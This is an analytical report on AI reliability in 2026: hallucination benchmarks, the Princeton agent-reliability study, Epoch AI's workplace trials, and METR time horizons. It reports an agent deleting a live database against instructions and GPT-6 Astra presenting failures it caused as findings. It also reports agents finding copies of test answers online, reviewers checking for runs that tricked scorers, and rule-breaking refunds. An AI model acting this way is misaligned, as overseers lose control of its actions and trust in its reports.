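An earlier study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), found that scaling and further training had made models less likely to leave a question unanswered. It compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest from 2023, on addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and rearranging information. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, an estimate of the percentage of people who would fail it. The researchers used 15 wordings for each kind of task and classed every answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

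Larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers much more often. OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense* reports that, among responses that were not correct, a growing share were wrong answers rather than non-answers. People who checked the answers often overlooked errors on difficult questions.

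Zhou and colleagues also looked for a range of easy questions on which users could trust a model completely. They found none except easy science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

"Less reliable" in the title of Zhou and colleagues' paper means that users find it harder to predict or notice errors, since accuracy rose. They counted a response as avoidant if it was not an answer at all, and models without further training often just continue the text. Some of the decline in avoidance therefore probably comes from models learning to respond to questions, not from their becoming less cautious.

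The follow-up on reasoning models is anecdotal. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which newer models, including o1-preview and o1-mini, failed in the same ways. They chose these examples to show failures, so the collection proves that the problems still occurred in the first reasoning models, but not how common they were. The SimpleQA results are more systematic evidence on avoidance. One reasoning model, o4-mini, declined 2.6% of questions and another, GPT-5-mini, declined 63.2%, so training a model to reason doesn't determine whether it will guess. The best models of late 2026 still make some errors on easy questions, as their persistent mistakes on Humanity's First Exam show.

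### Leading models without web search

AA-Omniscience gives the most recent figures on knowledge and guessing. The table combines results from Jackson and colleagues with later leaderboards from Artificial Analysis, all in per cent. Most of the wrong-answer shares are calculated from the accuracy and the index, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
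| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised test) | 79 | 12 | 9 |

Artificial Analysis revised its test in October 2026. The new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions and drops earlier ones that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the earlier version, so the table probably understates how much Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1.

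Factual knowledge and caution about answering can improve separately. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro but gave little more than half as many wrong answers, because it declined to answer far more often. GPT-5.5 answered about as many questions correctly as Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave wrong answers to 37% of questions, compared with 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fable 5.2 leads mainly because it answers more questions correctly. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time instead of declining.

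Google's newest models are far more cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have hallucination rates of only 4% on the revised test, so they can get at most about 4% of the questions wrong, but they also answer fewer questions. Fable 5.2 takes the top three places at different reasoning settings, the lowest with an index of 64, so no other model can have a higher index than that. At a 4% hallucination rate, an index of 64 would mean answering about 66% of the questions correctly, so the two Gemini models declined or only partly answered at least about a third of them.

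GPT-6 Astra fell between these extremes on the original test. Artificial Analysis gave it an index of 44, one point above Fable 5.1, although at most 65% of its answers were right. It therefore made up for having fewer right answers by giving fewer wrong ones.

### Do larger models know more or guess less?

Larger models probably know more, since they have more parameters to store facts in. When AA-Omniscience came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 was the most accurate model because of its three trillion parameters and the computing power used to pretrain it. This was partly speculation, because most companies keep the size of their leading models secret.

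A model doesn't need to be large to decline to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on one leaderboard for the original test, at 1%. But a model can reach a low rate by declining almost every question, which takes no judgment about what it knows. Jackson and colleagues also found that a model's general ability did not predict its hallucination rate well. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy but very different hallucination rates, which suggests that caution depends more on how developers train a model than on how much it knows.

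Jackson and colleagues ran the full test only once per model, after finding that the index barely changed over ten repetitions, so these results measure knowledge and caution better than consistency.

### With web search or a supplied document

Web search reduces the differences in what models know. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores from the FACTS leaderboard for leading models of late 2025, in per cent:

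| Model | From memory | With web search | Faithful to a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |

Gemini led Claude by 46 points when both answered from memory but by only 11 with web search. The columns use different sets of questions, so the difference between two columns doesn't measure the exact benefit of searching. Claude's low score from memory may reflect caution as well as lack of knowledge, since it declined to answer a third of the questions on SimpleQA.

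Even with search, the models failed on 16% to 27% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues argue that stored knowledge still matters, because a model must understand a question's context and acronyms to search for the right thing. Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a made-up answer over an admission of failure when the search finds nothing.

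The last column covers misreporting of a source. Even when given the source, these models fell short on three or four requests in ten. Gemini recalled far more facts than GPT-5 but was no more faithful to a document, so a model that can recall most facts may still misreport what a document says.

### Is some error unavoidable?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, argues that language models can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when they are uncertain, although many writers have called hallucination inevitable. It accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". By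 their theorem, such a model can't be calibrated in the way that pretraining encourages, so developers would have to train that calibration away.

The example proves that a model can avoid errors in principle, but few people would want a chatbot that limited. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model that is useful on unfamiliar questions therefore faces a trade-off between making mistakes and withholding answers that would have been right.

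In the SimpleQA experiment, GPT-5 avoided 30 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost seven right ones by declining whenever its two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro avoided 19 and lost ten. The check is therefore worthwhile for GPT-5 if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good, and for Gemini if it does more than about half as much. Even after the check, 9% to 20% of the four models' answers were wrong, and removing more of those would require a better way to detect which questions a model can't answer correctly.

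How cautious a model should be also depends on the question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* contrasts a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a false statement about how much weight a lift can carry. A confidence threshold of 50% for answering might be reasonable for the acronym, but even 90% would be too low for the lift.

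## Agents given the same task several times

An agent can act on its own mistake, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if someone believes it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention that Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They argue that a company can't judge whether to trust an agent from its success rate alone, because the rate doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same tasks every time, whether it can tell when it has failed, or how much damage it does.

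The Princeton team ran 15 models repeatedly on the same tasks under varied conditions. It concluded that about two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. The weaknesses it found are real, but the way the scores are calculated makes the gap between accuracy and reliability look larger than it is.

### Two sets of tasks and twelve measures

The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). The first set of tasks is GAIA, which has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. People typically answer over 90% of them correctly. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, the customer service test that introduced pass^k. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. On the full 50, the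 agents had looked less accurate and more overconfident, because a confident, correct answer counts as a mistake when the answer key is wrong.

On GAIA, agents could find the answers in a file in their working directory, and many went straight to web pages with copies of the test, according to the project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The team closed these loopholes for the final version of the study.

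All twelve measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on the tracker.

| Group | Measure | What it captures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Kinds of action | Whether runs use the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
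| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults, divided by normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Data formats | Accuracy with changed formats, divided by normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Rewording | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
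| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations | 0.39–0.88 |

### How the researchers disturbed the agents

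Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency by running every task five times with the same instructions. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes the random choice of tokens. Results can still vary, because a busy server may group calculations differently and so round numbers differently. Reasoning models ran at their default settings because users can't change their temperature. This may have made these newer models look less consistent than older ones run at temperature zero.

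GPT-4o reworded each instruction in five ways, imitating real users with typos, abbreviations and missing words. One original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording shortens this to "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" and adds that the figure should come from the latest census. Another names Paris, which saves the agent two steps, so the rewordings are not all equally hard.

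Tool faults hit 20% of the agent's calls. The most common were time-outs, server errors and messages that the agent had sent too many requests. However, the published pseudocode retries a failed call up to three times by itself, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. A call therefore fails for good only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

of the time. An agent that makes 20 calls would meet at least one lasting failure in about 35% of its runs. Most agents scored close to 1 on this measure, but the retries hid most of the faults from them.

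The third disturbance changed the format of the data. Rabanser and colleagues describe reordered fields as a typical hazard, but their published examples mostly rename fields, change dates and times, and wrap responses in an extra layer. In one airline record, `flight_number` became `flightNumber`, 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and the whole record was wrapped in a message reporting success. In GAIA, the disturbance could also remove capital letters from the question and add "please" and "thank you". These changes are mild, and most agents handled them well. An update that splits one database table into two would be a harder test.

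After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record of the run for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a cancellation the customer hadn't asked for.

### A formula that counts steady failure as consistent

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

The score equals twice the chance that two runs end the same way, minus 1. If each run has a 90% chance of success, two runs both succeed 81% of the time and both fail 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time and the score is 0.64.

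| Success rate | Two runs agree | Outcome consistency | All five runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 | 59% |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.001% |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0% |

An agent that nearly always fails gets the same consistency score as one that nearly always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy. A company can keep an agent away from tasks it always gets wrong, but it can't plan around failures that come and go. Still, a customer whose refund request fails every time would hardly call the agent reliable, and pass^k gives no credit for consistent failure.

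With five runs, a task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04, depending on whether five, four or three of the results match. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2, because four or five of its results would sometimes match by chance. An earlier version of the study mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a zero, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Princeton corrected the formula after four readers pointed out the mistake, and the overall trend remained.

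### Where the agents were weak

Outcome consistency was only modest. For the most consistent agent, which scored 0.87, two runs picked at random from the five ended differently about 8% of the time. For the least consistent, which scored 0.55, this happened 28% of the time. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order. The cost, time and number of calls also varied, typically by roughly 20% to 40% of the average. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

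Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more than technical faults did. The four most accurate agents kept only 84% to 90% of their accuracy when the instructions were reworded, which would take a success rate of 80% down to about 70%. This is surprising, given that leading models now handle reworded school arithmetic well. Most of the drop came from GAIA, a benchmark of open questions, where a slightly different reading can lead an agent to search for the wrong thing and build on what it finds. Airline requests are less sensitive to wording because they leave few valid actions however the customer phrases them.

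Newer models, particularly Claude models, were better at estimating how often they succeed, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed. On τ-bench, every agent was overconfident. Setting aside the tasks an agent was least confident about raised accuracy somewhat more than setting aside tasks at random for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but not for the other agents. Sending low-confidence cases to a person for review would have caught few of those other agents' mistakes.

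Safety improved most clearly. The least accurate agent broke a rule in 33% of tasks, and the most accurate did so in 1%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but nine of the 15 agents score below 0.5 for harm on the tracker, which means their violations were on average more severe than "medium". GPT-4o made all these judgments, and the researchers list its possible errors as a limitation.

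### Does reliability improve separately from accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that current agents are far from perfect, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. This is their answer to the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy would always succeed and could truthfully claim to be certain.

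The tracker has evidence for both sides. Its overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability (measured by the Brier score). It excludes safety because an average would hide a rare disaster. Across the 15 agents, this score has a correlation of about 0.92 with accuracy, so the most accurate agents are nearly always the most reliable ones by Princeton's own measure.

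Part of the link between accuracy and predictability comes from the formulas. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it would look more predictable as its accuracy rose, even though its confidence didn't distinguish successes from failures. The three most accurate agents come close to this case, with success rates of 79% to 80% and Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81. They would have scored better, about 0.84, by reporting 80% confidence after every task.

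Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. An agent that succeeds half the time can score anywhere from 0 to 1, but one that succeeds 80% of the time can't score below 0.36. The most and least accurate agents score highest. The four most accurate score 0.81 to 0.87, and the least accurate, which succeeds 16.7% of the time, scores 0.80. The ten in between score 0.55 to 0.73.

The reliability scale also makes progress look slow. Many agents already score above 0.9 on robustness, so that third of the overall score can hardly rise. The overall score rises from 0.69 for the least reliable agent to 0.87 for the most reliable, which looks small beside a rise in accuracy from 16.7% to 74.6%. The two improvements look more alike when measured by how much of the remaining shortfall is removed, since the gap to a perfect reliability score shrinks by 58% and the failure rate by 70%.

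Agents with about the same accuracy can differ in consistency. One agent with 50.3% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.55, and two of its runs on the same task end differently 28% of the time. Another agent with 52.8% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.73, and two of its runs end differently 17% of the time. Resistance to rewording is barely related to accuracy, since the agent that scores best on it succeeds at only half its tasks. The evidence is therefore stronger for particular weaknesses, such as sensitivity to wording and poor recognition of failures, than for a general claim that reliability hasn't improved.

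The choice of tasks limits even these conclusions. With 26 airline tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 8 points if an agent mostly gets the same tasks right each time, so small differences between agents could easily be due to chance. Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and a different scaffold could change the results. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA.

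### Models released since

The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The study doesn't include the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable models, so it doesn't show whether the pattern still holds at the end of 2026.

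Other tests suggest that newer models have become much steadier on tasks well within their ability. One example is GPT-6.2 Astra's high score for four correct answers in a row on Humanity's First Exam, though that test asks for single replies. Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which a player builds a deck of cards, is closer to an agent's work because it requires a long series of decisions. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in Epoch AI's test of the game, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty within six months. GPT-6 Astra won 98%.

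GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the hardest difficulty, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The same model can therefore be highly reliable or highly unreliable at the game, depending on the difficulty. The game is almost ten years old, so the models' training data probably included a lot about it. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs on the hardest setting of the game's 2026 sequel, which is easier than the original's hardest setting.

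### Epoch AI's own work

Benchmarks like these have rules that a program can check. Epoch AI has also tried models on its own staff's work, where success means a colleague would accept the result. In February 2026, one of its researchers gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job*).

In the larger October test, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no help from people. It got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would.

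*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores models by the share of rubric items they met. The rubric lists the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision.

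A score of 65% does not mean that a model is two thirds of the way to automation, because the items it gets right may be the easy ones, and a task is finished only when every item is right. People can use a partly correct result, but they have to find the faults first, which takes up some of the time saved.

The remaining errors were mostly errors of judgment. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures, which its own mistake had caused, as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, and rerunning a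 calculation would not expose either fault.

Each model attempted each task only once, so the test can't distinguish tasks a model can't do from tasks it does only sometimes. Task selection also lowers the scores. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score could stay flat while the share of Epoch's work that AI can do rises.

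Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

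## How long a task models can finish, and how often

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. It calls this the model's time horizon, and defines a task's length as the time skilled people take to do it. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours. Horizons at 50% have grown very fast. Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter, and figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that they are shorter still on real work.

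### Timing people, then testing models

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to training a classifier. A program scores each result. In January, METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to do it as quickly as they can. Typically, about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and used an expert's estimate instead.

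A model then makes six independent attempts at each task, with tools and limits on time and tokens. Reviewers check for runs where the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, not an agent. Agents usually finish several times faster. The estimates assume someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, so a person who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

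### From 50% to 80%, and on to 99%

METR's original method fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

- t is the time people need for the task.
- p is the model's chance of success, so p/(1 − p) is the odds of success.
- α reflects the model's ability.
- β is the slope. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the logarithm of the odds by β.

At a 50% success rate, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is the time at which α = β·log₂(t). Substituting this back into the equation gives the horizon at any other success rate:

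t_p = t₅₀ / 2^(ln(p/(1 − p))/β)

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 2^(1.386/β). The two horizons are closer together when the curve is steeper (β is larger).

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as a forum user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed from METR's report. The ratio between them is about 5.5, or 2.45 halvings, so β is 1.386/2.45, or about 0.565. The rest of the curve follows:

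| Success rate | Odds of success | Length of task on GPT-5's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 3.7 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 29 seconds |

Only the 50% and 80% rows are METR's figures. The others assume that the same curve holds at every length.

The choice of success rate can also change which model ranks higher. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest horizon at a 50% success rate, 1 hour 50 minutes compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. At 80%, o3 and Claude 4 Opus tied for the longest horizon at 20 minutes.

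METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar.

### The same tasks every time

GPT-5 failed consistently on some tasks and intermittently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of success, it would have succeeded in all six on only 1.6% of the tasks.

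Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If METR's curve gave the right chance of success for every task and the attempts were independent, all of a model's runs on a task would have ended the same way in about 60% of cases. They did so in 83%. A horizon is therefore an average over easier and harder tasks of the same length, and is a poor guide to whether a model will repeat its success on a particular task. Once a model has completed a task, it is more likely to do so again than the average suggests.

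The shape of GPT-5's curve also suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard. If errors accumulated as in the long puzzles, with the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work, a model with GPT-5's 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. GPT-5's was only 25 minutes, probably because some short tasks were hard for it for reasons other than length.

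### Why the half-minute figure is unsafe

Small errors in the measured horizons produce large errors in the 99% horizon. If GPT-5's true 80% horizon were twice as long as measured and its 50% horizon stayed the same, its 99% horizon would be almost five minutes instead of 29 seconds. An error of that size is quite possible, since METR (2026) estimated in a March note on its methods that the choice of tasks alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction.

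There is also a problem with the curve itself, which assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption by replacing log₂(t) with a flexible function f that can bend:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂(t))

The function can rise steeply in some places and stay level in others, but it can't fall, so longer tasks never count as easier on average. All the models share this function and slope, and differ only in α.

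The fitted function was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people half an hour were, on average, hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Under the straight-line assumption, GPT-5's success rate should rise from 78% on 30-minute tasks to 97% on two-minute tasks. Almost all of the flat region lies between GPT-5's 80% horizon and its supposed 99% horizon, so the straight line is a poor guide there.

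To test whether the flat region was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves to some groups of tasks and predicted results on others. Their predictions were better than a straight-line version's on all 12 measures, though sometimes only slightly. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two versions gave nearly the same curves, so the reanalysis gives little reason to doubt those models' 50% horizons. It focuses on the 50% and 80% horizons and does not give a better figure for the 99% horizon, which could be longer or shorter than half a minute.

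Because of the flat region, a model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

### A firm trend in uncertain units

The human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, accounts for this uncertainty and for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages the times. Counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some professionals fail is harder than the times from successful attempts indicate. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

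The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that doubles all the human times also doubles every model's horizon and leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

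Nguyen and Fithian reached a compatible result by estimating each model's ability, on a scale without units, from its results on all the tasks. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons. METR's chart may therefore be an excellent record of how models' ability at software tasks has grown, even if the times it gives are not quite right.

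### Longer tasks in November 2026

By early 2026, the best models were finishing so many of METR's tasks that their horizons had become hard to estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She says that there are few very long tasks, and that the time people need for them is more often a guess than it is for shorter tasks. No task took people more than 30 hours. In May, METR began labeling all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

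METR published a major update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Citing the technology news outlet The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

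That growth rate amounts to a tenfold increase every year. The working week is a rougher figure, and presumably refers to a 50% success rate, METR's usual threshold for headline results. Few people can be paid to spend a week on a test task, so human times at this length are likely to depend more on estimates. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that difficulty may not keep rising linearly beyond the range of the older tasks. If it levelled off again there, horizons would rise sharply without much improvement in the models.

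Longer horizons should also mean fewer failures on short tasks. If GPT-5's horizon grew tenfold and the slope of its curve stayed the same, its failure rate on a 25-minute task would fall from 20% to just under 4%. This is a large gain in reliability, but it requires a horizon ten times as long.

### Tasks that need judgment

A program can check the results of all METR's older tasks. Reinforcement learning has improved models most on this kind of work, because the training needs a score for every attempt. The November update therefore includes work that is harder to score. In one task, models designed an evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the results. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

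Press accounts of the evaluation-design task differ. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on work that depends on judgment. Both of Newsroom America's statements may be true, because a design can be competent even if METR wouldn't want to run it. If the reported ratings are right, models have improved at this task within a year but still don't do it well.

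These ratings can't be converted into hours, so nobody can say whether judgment is improving as fast as coding. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. But the weakness matches Epoch AI's experience with its own work, where most remaining mistakes were errors of judgment.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe how often agents succeed at the jobs employees give them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim does not include a success rate.

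OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), covers where its coding agents still perform unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

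Ramez Naam, who writes about technology, used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. As METR had not measured all the relevant models, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). He then compared these estimates with the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time inside each company:

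| Benchmark estimate at 80% success | Compared with work inside OpenAI | Compared with work inside Google |
|---|---|---|
| For the same models that the company used | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| For the leading model on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. He concludes that forecasters should rely on data like this instead of extrapolating from benchmarks.

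Comparing the same models is fairer, because the bottom row also includes any lead that another company had. That comparison still shows a gap of 33 to 41 times. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks, which favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them, while real work is messier. METR largely agrees. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks part of it. METR also warns on its time horizons page that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

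### Impossible tasks and other objections

Naam's article addresses three objections: that some of the tasks inside the companies were impossible, that the ECI may be the wrong index for the comparison, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied.

Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of the jobs employees assign can't be done, perhaps because an instruction is wrong or a file is missing. To succeed at 80% of all jobs, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones. On GPT-5's curve, this would reduce the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than five. If 20% of the jobs were impossible, an agent would have to complete all the others to reach 80%.

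Impossible jobs would shorten the 50% horizon much less than the 80% horizon. If 15% of jobs were impossible, GPT-5's 50% horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to about 88. Yet the gap between METR's tasks and real work seems to be large at 50% too. If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour jobs at OpenAI, their 50% horizon there is probably about two hours, compared with about a working week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's new tasks. That would be a roughly 20-fold gap, although the agents at OpenAI may have used a mixture of models. Impossible jobs could therefore explain much of the extra gap at 80%, but not most of the gap at 50%.

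The choice of index can't fully explain the gap either, because this rough comparison at 50% doesn't use the ECI. The index does make Naam's exact ratios uncertain, because he has to convert a score on many benchmarks into hours. But even if the benchmark horizons were too long by a factor of 2.3, the systematic error ErnestScribbler considered, the gap for OpenAI's models would still be a factor of about 14.

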